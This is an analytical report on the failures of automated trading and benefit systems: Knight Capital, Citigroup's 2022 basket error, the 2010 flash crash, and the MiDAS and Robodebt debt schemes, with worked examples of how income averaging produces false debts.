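Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than one second. The positions probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was running Power Peg, but even at a tenth of the average rate the account would have reached its limit in about eight seconds. An employee watching the screen could not have understood the problem and intervened that quickly, but an automatic stop could have halted the trading.

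A cap on positions can limit the loss from an error that nobody has identified. Suppose SMARS had stopped automatically when the unwanted positions reached $100 million. At the average rate, that would have taken about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same 7 per cent while getting rid of them, it would have lost about $7 million. The loss might have been lower, since smaller positions move prices less.

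Such limits can interrupt legitimate trading if they are set too low. Uber worried about similar false alarms when it suppressed emergency braking in its test cars. But stopping a router mostly leaves customers waiting, which is less dangerous than stopping a car suddenly and risking a collision. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them.

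Knight had another, less costly warning in October 2011. One of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened on Monday. Knight corrected the system involved and added a check to the exercise, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Its reviews under the new rule were similarly narrow. Employees concluded that Knight complied, but they had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

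### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, a typing error in an order at Citigroup's London securities business tested whether a large firm had learned to cap its losses. Two British regulators investigated the error: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through Citigroup's systems.

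On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader then looked at a field that normally shows a basket's value. The price feed was unavailable and the software had substituted a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see for a sale. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

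A single pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode all the others without reading the full list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and because of the missing price data it showed only that the system could not find the value. A final window did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

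| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | – | $1.4 billion |

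Citigroup's automatic controls worked much better than Knight's. The bank sold about 0.3 per cent of the mistaken basket and lost $48 million, roughly a tenth of Knight's loss. But it still sold 24 times as much as the trader intended. A major European share index fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

The difference was also partly due to the trader's choice of algorithm, which was designed to spread sales over the day. In just under 14 minutes, it sold $1.4 billion of the $189 billion it had to sell. This slow pace gave the trader more time to notice the error than a faster method would have.

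### What Citigroup had not copied

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, nine months after Knight's failure. By 2022, the block was set at $4 billion. The London desk had no such block. The FCA said one would have cancelled the entire order before any of it reached the market.

Even under New York's $4 billion limit, a trader who meant to sell $58 million could have entered a basket 60 times too large. A hard limit like this can prevent a catastrophe, but catching smaller mistakes requires lower limits or checks based on what a trader normally does.

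Citigroup had also weakened a control that suspended sales of a stock when its price moved too far. In March 2020 it raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and it did not review the change until after the accident. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

The staff responsible for monitoring trades missed the error, much as Knight's employees had missed the e-mails. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell, that desk called colleagues and searched news services for the cause. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader noticed the problem on a risk screen and cancelled the orders.

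A year before the basket trade, Citigroup's order router had a fault much more like Knight's. In January 2021, staff turned off some checks that another system already performed, and a software bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders. In May, the router began sending about 600 child orders a second for one client's order in one stock. The PRA reports that it had generated 1,066,493 child orders by the time technicians cancelled the parent order. The exchange spotted the problem first. Citigroup's monitors received no alert because the disabled check was supposed to generate it.

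The PRA had repeatedly criticised the trading controls at Citigroup's London business, and in August 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override warnings. The bank fixed most of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff identified between 2018 and 2022, but it still had no basket limit.

The FCA fined the London business £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million after discounts for settling early. The German regulator fined Citigroup's Frankfurt subsidiary another €12,975,000, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses* links that fine to the same trade and quotes the bank attributing the matter to an individual error. The British regulators accepted that the trader's mistake was the immediate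 cause but fined the bank for failing to contain it.

More recent evidence is more encouraging about order limits than about software changes. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money, and found that all had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many applied these controls on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The sample was small, and the FCA relied partly on the firms' self-assessments. The review also found that some firms had no formal written procedures for installing new trading software, nearly twelve years after the SEC had criticised Knight for the same omission.

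## The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, two years before Knight's failure, prices across the American stock market collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Several automated systems had followed their instructions, and their combined actions caused the crash. The official account describes no typing error or broken program, whereas investigators could trace Knight's loss to a missed server and Citigroup's to a number in the wrong field.

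The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, investigated the crash together. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out within two weeks and recorded a fall of more than 5 per cent within minutes. Their full explanation followed in September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

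### Futures and fast traders

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value depends on the S&P 500, an index of the shares of 500 large American companies. At that afternoon's prices, one contract represented about $55,000 of shares. A fund that owns shares and wants protection against a fall can sell E-minis instead of the shares. If the market drops, the fund gains on the contracts roughly what it loses on the shares. Because E-minis are easy to trade, their price tends to move first, and share prices follow.

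Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers buy from whoever wants to sell now and sell to whoever wants to buy next, usually for a tiny profit. They try to hold very little, since the price may move against them. High-frequency traders do something similar with programs that trade many times a second. In *The Flash Crash*, a study of every E-mini trade that week, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that about fifteen such accounts were responsible for a third of all E-mini trading in the three days before the crash. No rule required these traders to keep buying when prices fell.

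### From 2:32 to 3:08

Traders were already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece when a large investor began to sell. The joint report does not name the investor, but Mother Jones (2010) identifies it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The timeline below is in New York time and follows the passages of the joint report that Kirilenko and colleagues reproduce.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
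| 2:32 | The investor's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the morning's level; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40 |
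| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it started |

The seller set the program to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute. Tying sales to volume is a common precaution, because a busy market can usually absorb more. But the seller specified no minimum price or duration, so nothing in the program would slow the sales as the price dropped. The program produced the largest single-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

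Some of the buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. They bought the E-minis, which had become cheaper, while selling the corresponding shares or a fund that holds them. This spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market.

The pause came from an automatic safeguard run by CME Group, which owns the exchange. When a chain of orders is about to move the E-mini by more than six index points because no one is taking the other side, the exchange stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopens with an auction. Buying orders returned within those five seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to take in what has happened.

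The shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Ordinary investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share drops to a given price. These are meant to limit a loss, but they sell into a falling market, and that afternoon there were few buyers. Some orders met "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny at which dealers never expect to trade. CME Group names 3M, Procter & Gamble and Accenture among the shares that plunged. The exchanges afterwards cancelled trades at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so a sale at half that price still stood.

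Testing could hardly have found this in advance, because each firm in the flash crash could have tested its software thoroughly and found that it worked. Knight, by contrast, could have discovered its fault by inspecting its own eight servers. The closest thing to a defect in the flash crash was the selling program's lack of a price limit, which was a choice.

### How trading volume sped up the selling

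A volume target is based on the assumption that high volume means many willing buyers, but volume can also be high because traders keep reselling the same contracts. If a fast trader buys a contract and sells it a second later to another fast trader, who sells it to a third, each sale adds to the volume even though nobody wants to keep the contract.

In this invented example, ordinary investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and a program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total volume. Each contract it sells is then resold a fixed number of times within the minute. The table shows how many contracts the program sells.

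| Minute | No further trades | 5 further trades | 12 further trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,185 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,626 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 6,313 |

The ordinary investors behave the same way in all three columns. If each contract sold changes hands *k* more times, it adds 1 + *k* to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × (1 + *k*) more contracts in the next minute. If that product is below one, the sales level off, at about 1,960 a minute when *k* is five. Once *k* passes ten, the product is greater than one and the sales grow every minute until the order is finished.

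Something like this seems to have happened on 6 May. In his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle attributes part of the program's speed to an explosion of volume, as fast traders passed contracts among themselves like a "hot potato". Over the previous three days, the E-mini market had traded an average of 99 contracts a second. At that pace, a program selling 9 per cent of volume would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts, but it took about twenty minutes. This seven-fold difference is an upper limit on the effect of passing contracts around, because some of the extra volume came from frightened investors who wanted to sell or bargain hunters who wanted to buy.

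### The exchange's objection

The day after the joint report, CME Group (2010) issued a statement disputing the emphasis on its customer's order. It called the sales legitimate hedging and pointed out that they made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. The price fell fastest in the three and a half minutes before the pause, when the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of all sales. More than half of the order went through while the market was rising.

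Heavy selling cannot have been enough by itself to cause the crash. By the regulators' figures, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading paused. It sold them in about the next seven minutes, roughly twice as fast as before, while the price climbed. The difference was that more traders were prepared to buy after the pause.

The percentages are less persuasive. A seller's share of total volume looks small when much of that volume is traders passing the same contracts back and forth, and it is a poor measure of how much the rest of the market had to absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues provide a better measure by separating out investors who ended the day as substantial net buyers or sellers. During the fall, the sellers in this group sold about 34,000 more contracts than the buyers bought. The program alone sold about 35,000, roughly equal to the entire gap.

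In a panic, the program's rule would also produce a share below 9 per cent. The program based its target on the previous minute's volume, so its sales lagged whenever volume was rising quickly. In the last column of the invented example, its sales are only 5.5 per cent of the trading in the second minute. CME Group, which had its market's reputation to defend, did not mention this.

Analysts even disagree about how aggressively the program sold. Nanex, a supplier of market data, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, in which case it could hardly have driven the price down directly. But Menkveld and Yueshen, two economists who studied its trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available.

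### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders, and the study by Kirilenko and colleagues is the most careful test of that claim. The researchers had records from more than 15,000 accounts. They classified market makers and fast traders by their trading over the previous three days, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the grouping. Among the accounts that kept their holdings small, they labelled the sixteen busiest "High Frequency Traders". They then examined how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second.

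The sixteen fast traders' trading pattern during the fall did not differ significantly from their pattern on ordinary days. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and all the market makers and fast traders together never held more than 6,000, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. Economic theory predicts a crash in these circumstances even without bad news, because once sales exceed what intermediaries are willing to hold, only a much lower price will bring in other buyers. Kyle concludes that the fast traders' holdings were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it.

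Unchanged behaviour can still do harm when the circumstances change. The fast traders bought at first, which slowed the fall in price. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, as they would on any day when they held more than they wanted, and the price dropped further. On a normal morning, selling 2,000 contracts would barely have moved the price. By 2:45, that was nearly twice what buyers were still offering to take. The slower market makers kept what they had bought until trading resumed.

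The study has limits that matter for the argument over causes. It describes how prices and holdings moved together but does not claim to show which drove the other. It covers the E-mini but not the shares that fell furthest. It does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the research. Its data contain only completed trades, so cancelled orders do not appear.

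### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a day trader in London, with "spoofing" the E-mini market, and alleged that he had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. A spoofer places large orders that he means to cancel before anyone can accept them. Other traders see what looks like a crowd of sellers and lower their prices, and the spoofer profits from the drop. According to FIA (2015), the futures industry's association, the authorities said that Sarao had used a modified version of commercial trading software and had also entered orders by hand.

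In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and accepted $38 million in sanctions and a permanent trading ban (MLex, *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine*, 2016). He admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least twelve days between 2010 and 2014, including the day of the crash (CFTC, 2016).

Sarao's spoofing could help explain why so few buyers were left by 2:45, which the sale of 75,000 contracts does not explain by itself. But the market did not collapse in this way on the other eleven days, so his orders cannot have been enough on their own. Sarao admitted the allegations in the CFTC's complaint as part of a settlement, but his admission does not show how far his orders moved the price that afternoon. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash, and claimed that the regulators had concluded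 the same. That claim is hard to reconcile with the regulators' joint report, which puts the triggering sale in the futures market.

These explanations are compatible. False orders and worry about Greece may have reduced the number of buyers, the program sold far more than the remaining buyers could absorb, and the fast traders' own trading made the program sell faster. Arbitrageurs and stop-loss orders then spread the fall to individual shares. Nobody can test whether the crash would have happened without any one of these factors. If Sarao's contribution was large, deliberate wrongdoing partly caused the flash crash, although the other participants were doing ordinary business.

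### Price bands and trading halts

CME Group's pause had worked well enough that the company urged stock exchanges to adopt one too. Regulators first introduced the circuit breakers that applied during Knight's failure, then replaced them with price bands. An SEC notice of 2026 describes the current rules, known as "limit up-limit down". Exchanges must prevent trades in a share outside a band around its recent price. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses. The pause gives buyers time to return or, if there is real news, lets the price settle at a new level.

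The bands prevent trades like the worst ones of 6 May. A stop-loss order can no longer sell a large company's shares for a penny a few minutes after they traded at a normal price. The bands do less to stop a steady slide like the one in the E-mini, because they move down with the price.

Market-wide halts already existed in 2010, but the fall on 6 May was not deep enough to trigger them, and regulators later lowered the thresholds. Their main test came in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when they stopped American share trading on four days. On most of those days, the market closed lower than it had stood when the halt began. A pause can bring back buyers who have briefly stepped aside, as it did in 2010, but it cannot make investors think that shares are worth more during a pandemic, so these lower closes do not mean that the halts failed.

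The bands for single shares caused a different problem on 24 August 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, triggering trading pauses in hundreds of securities, many of them funds that hold baskets of shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it owns, which is difficult when the fund or some of those shares have stopped trading. Although the pauses made sense for each security separately, they made it harder to price the securities together.

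The price bands are also limited to the American stock market. They did not cover US government bonds, where Kirilenko and colleagues point to a similar episode on 15 October 2014, or Citigroup's mistaken sales in Europe in 2022.

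## Automated benefit debts in Michigan and Australia, 2013–2020

Knight Capital's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong because the losses appeared in the firm's own accounts. When a government system wrongly demands money from people on benefits, the agency gains money and the people it accuses lose it. Such errors can therefore last for years, as they did in Michigan from 2013 and in Australia from 2015. Both governments compared what people had told the benefits office with what employers had reported, and used software to turn the differences into debts.

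Like Knight's order router, both systems apparently followed rules that people had written. Elea Wurth, a partner at Deloitte, examined the Australian system for a public inquiry and found "relatively basic" automation but no AI, according to The New Daily's *Department withheld robodebt advice* (2023). The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, involved risk scores learned from data.

### How averaging produces a false debt

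Benefits for people on low incomes usually depend on what they earn each week or fortnight. Employers often report wages for much longer periods, such as a whole tax year. Income averaging estimates weekly or fortnightly earnings by dividing the total evenly over the period, as if the person had earned the same amount throughout.

Suppose Ana earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, including the 13 when she correctly reported no earnings.

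The size of this debt depends on the benefit rules. In an invented scheme, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, people can earn $150 before losing any of it, and each further dollar they earn reduces it by 50 cents. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would receive $175. The software calculates that the office overpaid Ana by $425 in each of thirteen fortnights. The table compares her with two other people who were on benefits all year under the same rules.

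| Person | Earnings | Reported to the office | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing | Correctly | $0 | $5,525 |
| Ben | $1,000 every fortnight | Correctly | $0 | $0 |
| Carla | $2,000 in each of two fortnights, otherwise nothing | No earnings | $1,200 | $50 |

Averaging gives the right answer for Ben because his income was steady. It misses nearly all of the money Carla owes, so it is poor at catching people who conceal earnings, and it is also harsh on people who don't. If Ana's employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software could have assigned all her wages to the fortnights she worked, but Australian employers only had to specify the tax year.

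Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, analysed the method for the Australian inquiry. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he explains that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have a steady income. Averaging is particularly likely to be wrong for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. People in both groups often need benefits, so the government was assuming a steady income for the people least likely to have one.

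### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and went into use in October 2013. By August 2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The most detailed description of how MiDAS worked comes from allegations in claimants' lawsuits. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal case, claimants alleged that the system looked for mismatches between their records and their employers' and then sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer had reason to check. They alleged that it found them guilty of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days or if they gave certain answers. The state could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and take money from wages and tax refunds.

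Michigan employers report wages by the quarter, and the lawsuit also alleged that MiDAS averaged those wages over every week of the quarter. Someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter and then claimed benefits would appear to have been working and claiming at the same time, just as Ana would.

MiDAS probably had other faults besides averaging. State records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major failure in importing data, which meant that the system often accused people based on incomplete information. The newspaper's report, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, adds that MiDAS ran for almost two years without active human oversight. It is unclear how many of the errors each fault caused.

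Even accurate data could not have justified treating an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, because fraud requires an intention to deceive and the person may never have seen the questionnaire. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits while underemployed in 2013, told Northern Express, a local newspaper, that she simply received a bill for almost $9,000. The state later cleared her.

### What Michigan's reviews found

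Under pressure from federal officials, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made automatically. The agency found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

The agency had not chosen these cases at random, so the 93 per cent reversal rate does not apply to everyone accused of fraud. It then turned to about 28,000 more cases and, by May 2017, had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). In August the agency announced its final result, which was that it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70 per cent, according to WKAR's *Michigan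 Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). If the 62,000 include the first 22,427 cases, the agency reversed about 58 per cent of the rest.

A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the person guilty of fraud. Some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, so the figures don't show that 44,000 people owed nothing. But MiDAS accused people of fraud and fined them for it, so every case without fraud was a false positive, even if the person had been overpaid. The percentages also cover only people who were accused. Calculating the share of honest claimants whom MiDAS accused would also require a count of those it didn't accuse.

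Michigan's final review covered people who had not appealed, and most of them were innocent of fraud too. An agency therefore cannot assume that innocent people will appeal. The state auditor had found that only 8 per cent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal, and that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which prevented them from appealing in time (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)).

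In 2015, Michigan began requiring employees to review fraud findings. It settled a federal lawsuit early in 2017. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised clearer forms and no collection of money while an appeal is pending. The agency also began refunding more than $20.8 million.

Refunds do not compensate people for the years they spent without the money. Claimants sued the state for damages in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not rule until July 2022 that they could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional right to due process. That autumn the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle. It later chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, according to the news site Bridge Michigan.

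### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax data for years before it introduced the scheme known as Robodebt. Under the older system, staff investigated the roughly 20,000 cases each year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before the department claimed a debt, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more precise pay records.

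A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, examined what replaced these checks. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), an entry on a law blog, reproduces much of the overview from the commission's final report. In 2015 the department proposed to process 866,857 past mismatches from three tax years, and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion. It reasoned that so many mismatches must include a lot of overpaid money. But a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the earlier manual reviews had probably already recovered most of what people owed.

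The department tested the scheme in 2015 and released an online version to a limited group in July 2016. The last stage of that limited release involved about 1,000 people. In September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week without having properly evaluated the earlier trials. It was now questioning about as many people in a week as it had previously investigated in a year, though a letter was not a completed review.

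Haste caused other faults. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. The department had not tested the screens with the people who would use them.

### Who had to prove what

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. Previously, officers had to gather evidence that a person owed money. Under Robodebt, the person received a letter with an income figure and a period, which might not match the time they had worked, and was told to explain any discrepancy online. If they couldn't, the software averaged the employer's figure to calculate a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

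People had to account for earnings from as long as five years before, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some had worked for employers that had since closed, and others were reluctant to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would use the website.

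In the 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, partly because letters about old claims went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Answering was also risky, because the website asked people to confirm the employer's figure without warning them that the software would then average it over the whole period. Many confirmed the figure because it was their correct income for the year. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

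The reversal also shifted the burden of an error from the department to the recipient. Sending one more automated letter took the department very little effort, but the person who received it might need to trace several former employers and reconstruct a year of casual shifts. When officers had to do some of this work for every case, they had a reason to choose cases carefully, and the software removed that reason.

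### The legal advice

Australian law bases benefits on a person's actual income each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, a memo to ministers stated that the scheme would need new legislation. By March, the proposal to cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. Cabinet approved the proposal, which did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the scheme would not change how the department assessed income.

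In December 2016 and January 2017 the Australian press published many accounts of plainly wrong debts, and one of a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. A lawyer at the Department of Social Services then wrote new advice that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", without citing any law or court case. When the Ombudsman asked for the older advice, officials falsely said that the scheme had changed since then. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report against their critics for the next two years.

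The tribunal that heard individual appeals kept rejecting averaging. The Department of Human Services corrected those people's debts but didn't challenge the decisions or change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other people with similar debts were unlikely to learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the government never asked for a final version.

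In 2019, a woman named Masterton brought the first challenge in the Federal Court, and the government responded by recalculating her debt as zero. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of its chief legal advisers, who concluded in September that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In November the government settled a second challenge, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. It announced on 19 November that it would no longer base debts solely on averaging.

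In July 2023 the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The commission also wanted agencies to publish the rules these systems use so that independent experts could check them.

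### Refunds and two settlements

According to the court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It announced refunds in May 2020. The table shows what it has agreed to pay since Robodebt ended.

| Payment | Amount (A$) |
|---|---|
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | About 751 million |
| Settlement of 2021, including legal costs | 112 million |
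| Compensation under the settlement of 2025 | 475 million |
| Legal costs under the settlement of 2025 | Up to 13.5 million |
| Administration of the settlement of 2025 | Up to 60 million |

The two settlements differ so much partly because of what the royal commission uncovered between them. When the court approved the first settlement, the judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He said that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy (Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021)).

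The commission's evidence allowed claimants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which alleges that officials knowingly or recklessly misused their powers. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised the proposal's development as social services minister and later became prime minister.

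The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the case, the compensation averages roughly A$3,500 per person. The law firm in charge expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

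Robodebt was supposed to save money, but the royal commission put its net cost at A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. The new settlement would raise that to about A$1.1 billion. The New Daily gives a cost of more than A$2.4 billion, which is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion of unlawful claims. If the figure was calculated that way, it counts debts the government had no right to collect as money the government lost.

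### Why the errors lasted

Newspapers described Robodebt's errors within four months of its full launch, and the Australian Council of Social Service explained the fault in averaging to the responsible minister in December 2016. The scheme continued for almost three more years, so most of the delay came from the government not accepting what others had already noticed.

The people who received debt notices had the best evidence about their own cases but little power to use it. The notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated, so it was hard to know what to dispute. Appealing took confidence and time, and some people paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't face the process or find the records. A successful appeal usually resolved only that person's case.

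Recovered money made the system look successful. A manager who judged averaging by the debts it raised would see $5,525 from Ana and $50 from Carla, and might conclude that the system had found one serious offender and one minor one. Both amounts are wrong, but the accounts would not show the errors. Robodebt's budget depended on such debts, and every false one counted towards the savings until somebody disproved it.

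Neither agency measured false positives in time to prevent the harm, though both could have done so cheaply. By checking 200 randomly chosen debts against employers' pay records, an agency can usually estimate the share that are false to within about seven percentage points. The Australian department had the legal power to demand such records and could have tested this method during its year of trials. Michigan counted its errors only after federal officials had raised concerns, more than a year after MiDAS had made most of them.

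### The officials' defence

Australian ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not really changed. Both claims had some basis, since governments have to recover genuine overpayments, some recipients did owe money, and compliance officers had sometimes used averaging before. But the officers had used it only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual income.

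Officials also said that averaging was the best available evidence and that they used it only when people failed to provide anything better. The second claim is hard to accept, because averaging produced debts for three-quarters of the people in the system. Employers could usually have provided better evidence, but obtaining it would have required the staff the scheme was designed to do without.

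Roughly 18,000 fraud findings survived the state's review, which suggests that MiDAS caught some real fraud. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency credited a new leadership team with correcting the problems. Steve Gray, who exposed the false accusations as an advocate for claimants and later ran the agency, was more critical. Michigan had restricted eligibility two years before MiDAS began, and the share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40 to 27 per cent by 2019. "That was baked into the system," Gray told Bridge Michigan. The fall also reflects the stricter laws, so it can't measure how many people the software wrongly turned away.

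Some Australian critics also blame government rather than software. ANU Policy Brief's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* argues that the Department of Human Services, whose only job was to deliver services, had no way other than Robodebt to meet demands for savings. On this view, the royal commission's reforms cannot prevent a repeat unless the government also changes how it prepares its budget.

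This is largely convincing for Robodebt. Perfect code would have produced the same false debts, because officials had asked for averaging. If Parliament had made averaging lawful, the debts would still have been unfair, because someone in Ana's position would still have had no income in the fortnights when she claimed. But the software determined how many people the mistake affected. At the old pace of 20,000 reviews a year, the department would have taken more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, and an officer who telephoned some of them might have heard that they had been out of work.

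If the failed data import caused many of the errors in Michigan, the software was more at fault there. Even so, the agency could have required evidence of intent before finding fraud, and left cases with missing data open until someone had checked them.

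## Fraud-risk scoring in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to decide which benefit applications its staff should check by hand. Michigan and Australia had used fixed rules to turn mismatched records into debts. Over roughly the same period, the Dutch authority demanded large repayments from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it treated as fraudsters because of a missing document or a small unpaid bill. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

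### Why a small error could cost the whole benefit

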